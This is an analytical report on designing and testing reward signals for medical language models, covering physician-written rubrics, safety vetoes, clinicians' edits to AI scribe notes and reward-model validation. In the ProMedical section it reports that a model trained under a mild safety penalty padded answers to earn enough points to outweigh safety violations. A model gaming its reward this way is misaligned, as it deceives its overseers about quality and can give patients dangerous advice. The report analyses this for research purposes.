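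The physicians' revisions added 4.1 points to the overall HealthBench score, about two fifths of the total gain from training on revised rubrics. On HealthBench Hard they added 1.7 points, about a tenth of the total gain. Lyu and colleagues give no margins of error. If the difference between two models' scores on one conversation has a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin is about 0.8 points for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench and 1.9 for the 1,000 in HealthBench Hard. On that assumption, the 4.1-point gain is larger than chance in the selection of test questions would explain, but the 1.7-point gain may not be. Neither margin includes variation between training runs, which only repeated training could measure.

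The fall in the safety and ethics score from 85.3 to 81.7 probably rests on very few questions. All seven scores on this test for the Qwen models that Lyu and colleagues started from or trained match whole numbers of passes out of 109, so the fall would be from 93 passes to 89. Even if the two models had differed on only those four questions, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight. So there is little reason to think that the physicians made the model less safe. Lyu and colleagues also have little support for their statement that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, because this is the only separate safety score they report.

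These results measure the effect of the physicians' editing but not of their votes, which the drafts already used. A fuller test would include drafts based on ordinary users' choices and drafts written with no preferred answer.

It is also unclear whether the editing helped because it added medical knowledge or because it made the criteria clearer. The revisions raised the model's score on a creative writing test by 4.8 points, more than they raised its HealthBench score. Medical knowledge can't easily explain that, but clearer criteria could, since a grading model applies them more consistently and rewards the model for following instructions more closely. Having a good editor without medical training revise the same drafts would help separate the two explanations.

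Models did all the grading. Qwen3-32B gave the same mark as GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard grader, in 87.6% of 11,446 judgements. A physician's correction affects training only if Qwen3-32B can detect whether an answer follows it, so subtle corrections may have had no effect. Many of the rubrics may also have gone unused. Most runs stopped improving within 20 training steps of 64 items each. If those items were questions, 20 steps would cover at most 1,280 of the 7,034 rubrics.

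On the same questions, the principles did about as well as the revised rubrics on HealthBench but slightly worse on the other five scores that Lyu and colleagues report. The principles may have done relatively well on HealthBench because three of the four dimensions that Lyu and colleagues used are close to HealthBench's themes of emergency referrals, uncertainty and communication suited to the user's expertise. Adding more questions then improved every score. A developer with a fixed budget may gain as much from covering more kinds of questions as from another round of revision.

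### Separating safety from proficiency

*ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory, because points for other qualities can make up for a danger. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each rubric into three parts. Proficiency criteria cover accuracy and completeness and have weights that add up to 1. Bonus criteria reward qualities such as empathy. Safety criteria act as a veto. Of two answers, the one with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency breaks ties, and bonuses break any that remain.

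For reinforcement learning, Geng and colleagues convert this order into a single reward:

reward = min(proficiency + α × bonuses, 1 + β) − λ × violations

Here α is the value of a bonus and 1 + β is the most that an answer can earn. The penalty λ has to be at least 1 + β. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.2, two invented answers would score as follows:

| | Thorough, warm answer with a dangerous dose | Short, safe answer |
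|---|---|---|
| Proficiency | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Bonuses | 2 | 0 |
| Violations | 1 | 0 |
| Reward if λ is 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Reward if λ is 1.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

With the smaller penalty, the dangerous answer gets the higher score. Geng and colleagues saw signs of this in training, when a model under a mild penalty wrote very long answers that earned enough extra points to outweigh its safety violations.

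The veto is weaker in training than the hard constraint they describe, because it works only when the model sometimes writes a safe answer. GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group of eight. If all eight contain a dangerous dose, the most complete of them still scores above the group's average, and training makes that answer more likely.

The reward model also scores answers on one criterion at a time. Its input is the question, the answer and the criterion, and it learns which of two answers meets that criterion better. A pair of answers with 12 criteria becomes 12 training examples. The developer can then see whether an answer lost because of a dose or because of its tone, which a single score would not show.

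Physicians contributed less to each rubric than they did in *ClinAlign*. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics for about 50,000 questions, following a template from experts. In each cycle, medical professionals corrected 500 rubrics, which became examples for the next cycle. By the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review. Ten physicians also checked the 795 test items. They spent about 30 minutes on each item and earned about $4 for it, or $8 an hour, a third of the rate Lyu and colleagues paid.

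An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Geng and colleagues' reward model scored 53.6 on HealthBench, a test they had not written. The same model scored 46.3 to 47.4 when trained with three other sets of rubrics or preferences. This comparison changes the rubrics, the reward model and the veto at once, so it doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

The veto is a sensible design, but the reported figures can't show how large its benefit is. Geng and colleagues report that replacing it with a milder penalty lowered the reward model's safety accuracy from 90.26% to 82.65%. But in their main results, this reward model's safety accuracy for comparisons is 87.39%, and 90.26% is its accuracy on proficiency. The test has 230 safety pairs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 230 gives 90.26%. They also report in the abstract that the trained medical model gained 22.3% in accuracy and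 21.7% in safety, figures that match the reward model's results.

A veto also gives great power to whoever writes it. To illustrate how experts refine such rules, Geng and colleagues present a case study of a question that begins "If you are a doctor" and describes an 83-year-old aunt with liver cancer. A reply triggered the safety veto by stating that it came from an AI and not a medical doctor. But one of the three psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues studied wanted that statement in every answer. If the rule were an ordinary criterion, the reply would lose a few points for breaking it, but a veto would put the reply below any answer with no violations, however poor.

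### Criteria that clinicians write themselves

Clinicians who write a rubric from scratch can't copy a model's omissions. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics for notes by an AI scribe called Hyperscribe. Each clinician read the visit transcript and the patient's background, compared three to five versions of the note, and picked the best and the worst. She then wrote her criteria, starting from either an empty rubric or a partly filled one that she could change freely.

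Her rubric was then tested to see whether it matched her judgement. A model used it to score the best and worst notes three times each, and the rubric passed only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 1,646 were accepted, or about 3.5 attempts for each accepted rubric.

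Some attempts probably failed because the scoring model was inconsistent, but the number suggests that clinicians often can't write down the reasons for a clear preference on the first try, even when they have just compared the notes. Someone who rewrites a rubric until it passes may end up with criteria that fit only those two notes. The clinician could guard against this by ranking the remaining notes and checking whether the finished rubric puts them in the same order. *ClinAlign*'s rubrics could be tested in a similar way, because each comes with a preferred answer that should score higher than the other.

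Whether it is worth writing rubrics from scratch depends on what the model would have produced. Gunjal and colleagues let the models that wrote their rubrics consult reference answers, as a stand-in for an expert. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) uses model-written rubrics based on published case reports. A senior medical student checked 130 of the rubrics and rejected four (3.1%, 95% interval about 1% to 8%). The student could check each rubric against the case report, but might not notice what an experienced specialist would have added.

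Even when physicians write a rubric, it can depend heavily on one person's judgement. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), physicians wrote 3,318 criteria for 399 diagnostic cases, and one other physician gave each criterion a weight from 0 to 10.

### Making a vague criterion checkable

Suppose a clinician says a good reply to the headache patient "warns her about serious causes without frightening her". Two graders could easily disagree about whether an answer does this. A checkable version might have five items worth one point each. The table applies them to three invented answers. C is short and calm. D opens with three paragraphs about fatal brain haemorrhages and ends with the advice. E reassures her and asks whether she has any of the warning signs before advising her.

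| Item | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names sudden, severe onset as a reason for emergency care | met | met | not met |
| Names fever with a stiff neck | met | met | not met |
| Names weakness on one side or trouble speaking | met | met | not met |
| Tells her to go at once if any of these appears | met | met | not met |
| Says that most headaches have no dangerous cause | met | met | met |
| Score | 5 | 5 | 1 |

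The items are much easier to mark than the original sentence. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar item that most graders could check. If a parent asks about giving a child a cold medicine on top of acetaminophen, the answer must mention that the cold medicine may also contain acetaminophen and that the combined dose can damage the liver.

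But D gets full marks on the headache rubric, although it will frighten the patient, because the items cover only what an answer mentions, not its order or proportions. E gets a low score, although many clinicians would ask questions first. The developer can add an item that limits warnings to a third of the answer, and can count a question about a warning sign as naming it. But the limit on warnings then penalises a good answer to a patient who does have a stiff neck and fever, which should be almost entirely warning. An exception for such patients would fix that, but only until someone finds another case the rubric scores wrongly. The clinician who wrote the original sentence would have handled all of these cases without a rule, and she may be unable to state part of her standard.

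Yes-or-no items also give the same zero to an answer that omits the dose and one that gets it wrong. *ConRub-Med* (2026) keeps its criteria simple and has the grader mark the required content as correct, missing or wrong.

Long checklists need pruning. *FaithMed* (2026) breaks broad criteria into yes-or-no items, has a model mark many answers against them, and measures how often each item applies, how often answers meet it and which items are correlated. A model then merges or rewrites items, and a medical expert makes the final edits. This removes duplicates efficiently, but an item that nearly every answer meets can still be useful. "Doesn't recommend a lethal dose" has little effect on training while all answers comply, but it matters a lot if the model later begins to break it.

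### Expert opinion or published guidelines

*GAPS* (2025) argues that rubrics like HealthBench's have no stated basis in evidence, because people write and weight each item without explaining why it matters more than another. It generates its own criteria automatically from guidelines, using GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every criterion that makes a medical claim to the passage that supports it. It draws on about 40,000 documents in three tiers, with evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents at the top, then professional consensus statements, then textbooks and hospitals' standard procedures. Each link records the document's version and the patients it applies to.

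Guidelines draw on far more evidence than a few clinicians have seen, and an outsider can check whether a criterion follows them, but they are written for typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, discuss an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet who struggled to take all her pills. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that bases its answers on authoritative documents, recommended a higher dose of her diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. Her physician had recognised that another heart drug was causing the swelling, stopped that drug and lowered the diuretic dose, and she recovered. A criterion that said "increases the diuretic for fluid overload" would have rewarded the wrong answer. This is one case, chosen to make the point, but side effects that look like a new disease are common enough for the problem to matter.

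Guideline collections can also draw heavily on a few countries. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collected 32,155 recommendations, 63% of them from Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany. If a developer uses such a collection elsewhere, its drugs and referral habits may not match local practice, the same problem that can arise from hiring clinicians abroad.

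Developers who ask clinicians for standards may get much the same content as they would from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 1,135 criteria that clinicians had set for HealthBench Professional, a related test built on conversations with medical professionals. About 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies find that clinicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time in practice. The two percentages measure different things, since almost any sound criterion will match some document if one searches enough of them. But Kaul and Khurshid may be right that clinicians who grade in the abstract rely on official advice and leave out what they know from experience. Asking them what they would do for a relative might bring out more of that knowledge, since one study found that physicians may follow guidelines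 less closely when treating family.

*CLR-voyance* (2026) takes its criteria from the patient's later hospital record. A model reads what happened next and what the care team did, then writes criteria for judging an answer based only on the earlier record. This brings in facts that neither opinion nor guidelines contain. However, the team may have chosen poorly, and one patient's recovery doesn't show that the treatment caused it.

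Guidelines are the better starting point for doses, drug interactions and treatment thresholds, and clinicians can add the exceptions. When Geng and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model access to guidelines and research papers, accuracy on an outside preference test changed by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, depending on how they used the rubrics in training. The effect was small, perhaps because the model had already learned most of the content. The stronger reason to use guidelines is that the developer can trace each criterion to its source and update it when the guidance changes.

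Guidelines offer little on some matters, such as tone or whether to ask a question before giving advice. Criteria for these have to come from clinicians, and a developer can record how many gave a view and how many agreed. A rule that two of three psychiatrists supported shouldn't have the same standing in a rubric as a maximum safe dose.

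## Learning unwritten standards from clinicians' corrections

A rubric contains only the standards its writers managed to put into words. When clinicians correct a model's draft, they also apply standards they couldn't have stated beforehand. Developers can readily get such corrections from the edits doctors make to AI scribes' drafts, but they have to work out what each edit means.

### Tacit knowledge

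Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of knowledge that people can use but can't explain. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with skills such as cycling. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong idea of how they do it. Polanyi argues that people attend to a whole, such as a familiar face, by relying on details they aren't attending to. Switching attention to the details can spoil a skilled performance.

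Polanyi makes the same point about diagnosis. A student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but has to learn to recognise it at the bedside. Understanding Society's *Tacit knowledge* (2009) recounts Polanyi's example of a trainee learning to read X-rays. The trainee first sees a meaningless pattern of light and dark, and eventually sees a lung with a tumour.

A tacit standard is one that clinicians apply but cannot fully state. Analysis can make part of it explicit, as studies of movement do for physical skills, but Polanyi thinks the result is always incomplete. In Polanyi's time, British police built likenesses of suspects from 550 slides of facial features, but the picture was still only one clue among others. A rubric can be incomplete in the same way. The headache answer, for example, met every item but would still have frightened the patient.

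People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In experiments that Polanyi cites, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones they were. Training a model only on clinicians' stated reasons may therefore teach it rules that the clinicians don't follow. Polanyi's pupils learn from examples and work out for themselves what the teacher can't tell them. A model can do the same if it is trained on clinicians' choices and corrections, but those examples also contain the clinicians' slips and habits.

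### When a model of a clinician beats the clinician

Goldberg (1970) tried a simple version of this in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysing 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses.

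The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. Of the 29 formulas, 25 (86%) did better than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the formulas still did better. A formula always gives the same profile the same score, while a psychologist may rate it differently when tired.

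Goldberg's averages also show what the formulas lost:

psychologist's accuracy = 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.29

Here 0.31 is the formula's accuracy, and 0.77 is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula's predictions. The 0.05 is accuracy that the psychologists gained from patterns a weighted sum can't express, such as a score that matters only when another is high. The result differs slightly from 0.28 because the inputs are averages. Replacing a psychologist with a formula therefore gained about 0.07 by removing the psychologist's inconsistency, and lost the 0.05 from those patterns. With enough examples, a more flexible model could in principle be consistent and also learn the patterns.

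Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better still (a correlation of 0.35), and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse (0.33). The main result is also less secure than it appears from the 86% figure. Goldberg marks three of the seven patient samples as uncontaminated, presumably because the questionnaire had not influenced the diagnoses. The formulas did better in two of these, which had 119 patients in total, but the psychologists did better (0.20 against 0.13) in the third, which had 181.

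A model can outperform a clinician without having learned the clinician's standard. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even weighted sums with random weights could beat human judges, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. In a university admissions example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, an equal weighting of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48 with later ratings by teaching staff, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement.

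A reward model is also a model of the clinicians whose judgements it is trained on, and training can average out their random errors. But Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if the judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

### Four meanings of one edit

Suppose the headache patient visits a clinic, where an AI scribe drafts the note. Before signing it, the doctor adds three words: "No neck stiffness." There are at least four possible explanations:

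| What happened | Kind of edit | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The patient said that her neck moved freely, and the draft left this out | An error fixed | Include such statements |
| The doctor examined her neck without saying anything, so the recording contains no trace of it | A fact the model never had | Leave the finding out, or ask whether the doctor examined the neck |
| The doctor adds this line to every headache note because she once missed a case of meningitis, but few colleagues do | A personal habit | Include it for this doctor only |
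| Most doctors would add it for a headache like this, to show the next reader that they had considered meningitis, though no guideline tells them to | A shared unwritten standard | Include it for every doctor, if the information is available |

The signed note is identical in all four cases, and more than one explanation can apply. If the doctor examined the neck without saying the result aloud, and most colleagues would have recorded it, the model should learn that the finding belongs in the note without learning to invent it. The recording can show whether the model was given the finding. To tell one doctor's habit from a shared standard, the developer needs to know what other doctors do.

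### What clinicians change in practice

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the signed notes of 241 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. In 71,173 pairs of note sections, the clinicians mostly cut text. The number of lay terms fell by 28% and clinical terms by 29%.

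A preference for professional terms over patients' words, such as "hypertension" over "high blood pressure", explains few of the clinicians' edits. Cho and colleagues found that a lay term disappeared and its clinical equivalent appeared in only 5.8% of sections, and these changes accounted for about 1.2% of the lay terms removed. Two of the most frequent were "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug", which do little to make a note more professional.

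Clinicians differed greatly in how much they edited. Among the 207 with enough notes to compare, 28 heavy editors removed an average of 133 lay terms, while 175 moderate editors removed about 17. The other four changed nothing. These groups did not differ significantly by specialty, which suggests that how much clinicians edit depends largely on the individual. If a developer gives every edit equal weight, a heavy editor's note may have about eight times the influence of a moderate editor's.

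Total counts of edits can also suggest a standard that isn't there. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied words that express uncertainty, such as "likely" and "may", in 62,811 note sections. Where clinicians replaced text, they removed 6,990 of these words and added 10,381. Zhou and colleagues conclude that edits tended to make notes less certain. However, the new text was longer, averaging 5.45 words per section compared with 3.8 before. The rate of hedging barely changed, from 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words, so clinicians may simply have written more.

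Direct substitutions are better evidence. The most common replaced "likely" with "possibly", but it occurred only 71 times. Even if clinicians do prefer to hedge, that might not serve patients. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. A whole profession can share such a standard, and a model trained on its edits would learn it.

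### How often clinicians add facts the model never had

Jeong and colleagues, most of whom had worked at the AI scribe company Abridge, trained models on clinicians' edits as well as describing them. They first examined the diagnosis-and-plan section of real notes from more than 50 specialties. They divided each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single reason.

The estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded change comes from multiplying two figures. Software based on a language model flagged 57% of the 30,000 notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 notes and confirmed 80% of the flags (0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%). With only 20 notes checked, the true share of correct flags could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. The software may also have missed some ungrounded edits, so the real figure could be higher.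 Such edits are clearly common, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 45%.

### A simulated set of edits

Real edits to patients' notes are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from the notes written before discharge. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for that patient, first in content and then in style. The facts it added therefore came from clinicians, but some were missing from the earlier notes, so the dataset contains ungrounded edits like those in real use.

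Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits, with three judging each one. At least two of the three called each edit reasonable, and all three did for 22 edits. They also judged that 21 edits agreed with the clinician's summary and that the other four didn't change any clinical content. But under their instructions, they could call an edit reasonable even if they wouldn't have made it themselves, and they judged one edit from each summary. Their review therefore shows that the edits were sensible, but not that clinicians edit this way.

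Simulated edits may not resemble clinicians' real edits. The simulated edits nearly tripled the average length of one model's drafts, from 107 words to 305, while the clinicians in Irvine mostly made drafts shorter. Some of this difference may come from comparing hospital summaries with clinic notes, but real edits may still contain a very different mix of additions and cuts.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

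Jeong and colleagues trained each small model to reproduce the edited versions of its own drafts. They also made filtered versions, in which GPT-5.5 labelled every edit and reversed the ungrounded ones before training. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, they varied the share of ungrounded edits that they reversed:

| Training data | Overlap with medical terms in clinicians' summaries | Claims supported by earlier notes | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
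|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits reversed | 0.382 | 78% | 2.21 |
| 50% reversed | 0.372 | 81% | 2.40 |
| 75% reversed | 0.376 | 83% | 2.72 |
| All reversed | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made the model's summaries more like clinicians' summaries but much less accurate. The model had learned to include the kinds of facts that clinicians include, whether or not the notes contained them. Reversing all ungrounded edits kept 93% of the gain in overlap with clinicians' summaries and restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. A developer who measured only overlap would have judged the raw edits the better training data.

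Accuracy also fell for the other two models when they trained on raw edits, from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma-3-4B and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama-3.1-8B. With filtered edits, Gemma's accuracy rose to 3.16.

The filter has to be thorough. Reversing the last quarter of Qwen's ungrounded edits raised accuracy by 0.60, almost as much as reversing the first three quarters (0.78). But the labelling software agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was grounded only 75% to 80% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the labelling and reversing instead of GPT-5.5, Qwen's accuracy reached only 2.85. The edits may have been easier for GPT-5.5 to classify because it had written them. The records may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, so some edits that looked ungrounded may have had support at the time.

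Eight nurse practitioners then compared summaries from the trained models with summaries from the starting models for ten hospital stays. They judged only how well the earlier notes supported each summary, with three reviewers for each comparison:

| Training data | Better than starting model | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits reversed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits reversed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

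Ten stays are too few to show which filter is better, but the result for raw edits agrees with the fall in accuracy.

Reversing an ungrounded edit also discards useful information. If a doctor adds "No neck stiffness" after a silent examination, the finding is missing from the model's input, but the doctor's decision to record it may reflect a standard that the model should learn. A developer could replace the finding with a question, such as "Neck stiffness?", and train the model to prompt the doctor. Jeong and colleagues did not test this.

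### Telling shared standards from personal habits

Jeong and colleagues also had the software label each edit as global, meaning that most clinicians would make it, or personal. The nurse practitioners judged 25 of these edits, and the software agreed with the majority of them on only 13 (52%). The researchers had chosen the sample so that about half the edits had each label, so random guessing would also have matched about half the time.

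The nurse practitioners matched each other more often than the software matched them. All three gave the same answer on 16 of the 25 edits (64%). If they split two to one on the rest, any two of them agreed 76% of the time on average. Experts therefore seem to share some sense of which edits their colleagues would make, while the software showed no sign of it. The sample was small, so the software's true match rate could be anywhere from 31% to 72%. The sample also included many unusual edits, such as formatting changes that the software labelled as global. The software might do better on an ordinary mix of edits, where most formatting changes are personal.

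Filtering edits by these labels can make summaries worse. The software labelled about 30% of all edits personal. Reversing these along with the ungrounded edits made Qwen's and Llama's summaries less like clinicians' summaries than reversing only the ungrounded edits did. Jeong and colleagues suggest that some of the "personal" edits were useful. The labels matched the experts' views poorly, so the filter may well have removed shared standards along with personal habits.

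One clinician's edit gives no direct evidence of what other clinicians would do. Software can only guess, and so can an expert, though the expert has worked with colleagues and read their notes. A developer can instead give the same draft to several clinicians and count how many make the same change. Suppose 80% of the profession would make an edit that reflects a shared standard, and 10% would make one that reflects a habit. If five clinicians edit the draft separately, there is a 94% chance that at least three will make the first edit, and a less than 1% chance that at least three will make the second.

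The five clinicians should come from different hospitals, because colleagues in one department may all follow the same local template. Paying five people to edit every draft would be expensive, but having them edit a few hundred would be enough to find out how well cheaper methods work. One such method is to check how often different clinicians make the same kind of change in similar notes that they have already signed.

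### Overrides of AI advice

Clinicians also correct a model when they reject its advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. The paper proposes treating each override as a preference label that ranks the clinician's action above the model's recommendation, whereas developers usually treat overrides as a failure of the alerts. A model can learn more from an override than from a choice between two of its own answers, because the clinician may choose something the model would never have suggested.

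The proposal comes from a company called Altitude and grew out of a system in use with patients, but the paper reports no results. Its figures are illustrations, and Singh and colleagues write that validation is "underway".

Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons why a clinician might override a model's advice. The clinician may know something about the patient that the record lacks, disagree with the advice, have no time to follow it, be bound by a local protocol, or lack the confidence to carry it out. Only disagreement counts directly against the advice. Suppose a model recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure, and 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they have never started anyone on the drug. A model trained on these overrides would learn to stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression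 bias.

Their remedy is to give each clinician a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and to weight that clinician's choices by

weight = β₀ + β₁ × κ

Whether this works depends on the constants β₀ and β₁, for which they give no values. If the 35 clinicians who referred the patient have a κ of 0.2 and the other 15 have a κ of 0.9, the 15 outweigh the 35 only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀.

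The capability scores are a bigger problem because they are circular. Singh and colleagues would estimate them from how well the reward model predicts each clinician's choices, but the reward model learns mainly from clinicians with high scores. A clinician with a sound minority view would therefore look incapable, as can also happen when a developer estimates skill from agreement with colleagues. Singh and colleagues recognise this and would check the reward model against patient outcomes. This is difficult because clinicians may override advice most often for their sickest patients, who would do worse whatever anyone decided.

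They also warn that if the most capable clinicians share a bias, the weighting strengthens it. And once a model stops giving some piece of advice, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the model may never receive evidence that the advice was right.

Developers can turn edited notes into preference pairs too, with the signed version as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one. Direct preference optimization on these pairs would also make the model more likely to add ungrounded content, so they need the same filtering.

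### Why an unedited sentence is not proof of approval

If a developer trains a model on signed notes, the model is trained to imitate every sentence the clinician left alone, even those she only tolerated or never read. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, so the acceptances are almost uninformative. The four clinicians in Irvine who changed nothing may have received excellent drafts, but no one can tell from the notes alone.

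How much an unedited sentence proves depends on how many faults the clinician catches. Suppose 10% of draft sentences have a fault and clinicians never change a sound one:

| Share of faults that the clinician corrects | Share of unedited sentences with a fault |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| None | 10% |

The model wrote these sentences itself, so training on them reinforces its existing faults. The experiments by Jeong and colleagues probably understate this problem. They instructed their simulated editor to compare every detail of a draft with the clinician's summary, but a doctor at the end of a clinic is unlikely to check so thoroughly.

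Corrections probably miss unwritten standards most often. Busy doctors will correct a wrong dose but may leave a clumsy assessment that they would never have written themselves. If they do this often, their signed notes will make it look as if they approve of the model's style when they have only put up with it.

A developer can measure how much clinicians catch by planting faults of fact, emphasis and tone in drafts from past visits and asking the clinicians to edit them. Planting faults in live notes would put patients at risk. Another clinician can also review a random sample of unedited sentences and mark those she would have changed. The developer can then give unedited text less weight in training, or leave out notes from clinicians who rarely change anything.

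### Evidence that a model has learned a tacit standard

If clinicians can't fully state a standard, a model's explanation can't show whether it has learned that standard. Its judgement has to be tested on new cases instead. The model has learned the standard if its judgements match those shared by clinicians who supplied none of its training data.

A model can learn one doctor's habits and apply them perfectly to that doctor's next patient, so testing it on new cases alone doesn't show that it learned a shared standard. Goldberg tested the formulas on new patients, but each formula described only one psychologist. Jeong and colleagues kept test patients separate from training patients, but summaries by the same clinician could appear in both sets. Neither study can therefore show that a model learned the standards of a profession. If a model matches the clinicians it was trained on in 80%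 of new cases and outside clinicians in 60%, much of what it learned was probably specific to the clinicians who trained it.

A developer can test whether a model has learned an unwritten standard by using pairs of answers that score the same on the rubric but where outside clinicians still tend to prefer the same answer. Suppose two outside clinicians agree on 75% of these pairs. A model that agrees with them half the time has learned nothing from the corrections that wasn't already in the rubric, while one that agrees 75% of the time judges about as well as a colleague would. The developer should also test crude rules, such as always choosing the shorter answer. If one of these rules does as well as the model, an unwritten standard isn't needed to explain the model's choices.

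Outside clinicians can make the same mistakes as the clinicians whose corrections trained the model, so the developer should also check the model against guidelines or patient outcomes where these can settle a question.

The test also needs cases where the usual correction would be wrong. A model that has learned only the phrase "No neck stiffness" will add it wherever it appeared in the training notes. A model that has learned the standard will include the finding when a patient with a headache and fever has had her neck examined, ask about it when the recording contains no examination, and leave it out of a note about a sprained ankle.

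## Testing the reward model before relying on it

During reinforcement learning, the medical model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, so a developer should check the scores for faults before training starts. The basic test is to hold back some of the clinicians' labels and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the clinician chose. This accuracy can mislead in several ways, and having few annotators makes most of them worse.

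### Holding out clinicians as well as answers

The simplest split sets aside a random tenth of the labels. If three clinicians judged every pair, the training set will contain a colleague's label for 99% of the pairs in the test set. The reward model can then score well by remembering what the colleague chose. Moving whole questions to the test set, with all their answers and labels, prevents this. But the same clinicians still supply both sets, so the developer needs other splits too:

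| What the developer holds back | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Random labels | Very little, because the model has seen nearly all the test pairs |
| Questions | The model predicts these clinicians' choices on new questions |
| Clinicians | The model predicts other clinicians' choices on familiar questions |
| Questions and clinicians | The model predicts other clinicians' choices on new questions |
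| Answers from a newer model | The scores still work on a style of answer that the training set lacked |

Jafari and colleagues studied three psychiatrists. If a developer splits their ratings by question, all three influence both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by learning their average. Training on psychiatrists A and B and testing on C would reveal C's rule about disclaimers, because the model would rate nearly every answer without one higher than C did.

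The number of held-out clinicians limits how precise the result can be. Suppose the reward model's accuracy varies from one clinician to another with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With three held-out clinicians, the margin of error is about 7 points, however many labels each of them gives. With 12, it is about 3.4 points. A developer with only 12 clinicians can still test on all of them by dividing them into four groups of three and training four reward models, each tested on the one group left out of its training.

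They are still outsiders from the same pool, though, so at least a few test clinicians should come from another hospital, country or recruiter.

### How accurate a reward model can be

Even a perfect judge won't match every label, because the test clinicians make mistakes too. If each clinician picks the better answer with probability p and their errors are independent, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives the rate at which a perfect judge would match one clinician:

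p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

At HealthBench's agreement rate of 77.5%, p is 0.87. A reward model with 80% accuracy is therefore closer to perfect than it seems.

But the ceiling is lower if clinicians disagree because their outlooks differ. Suppose they are unanimous on 55% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 45%. Two clinicians still agree 77.5% of the time, but no judge can do better than a coin flip on the divided pairs, so the highest possible accuracy is also 77.5%. These two cases are the extremes, and the true ceiling lies somewhere between them:

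| Agreement between two clinicians | Ceiling if they are unanimous or evenly divided | Ceiling if their errors are independent | The same, against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 77.5% | 77.5% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A score above the ceiling usually means that test labels have leaked into the training data. A useful score must also beat what a grader could get without reading the responses. That baseline is 50% for preference labels in random order, but HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answers "met" would match them 77% of the time.

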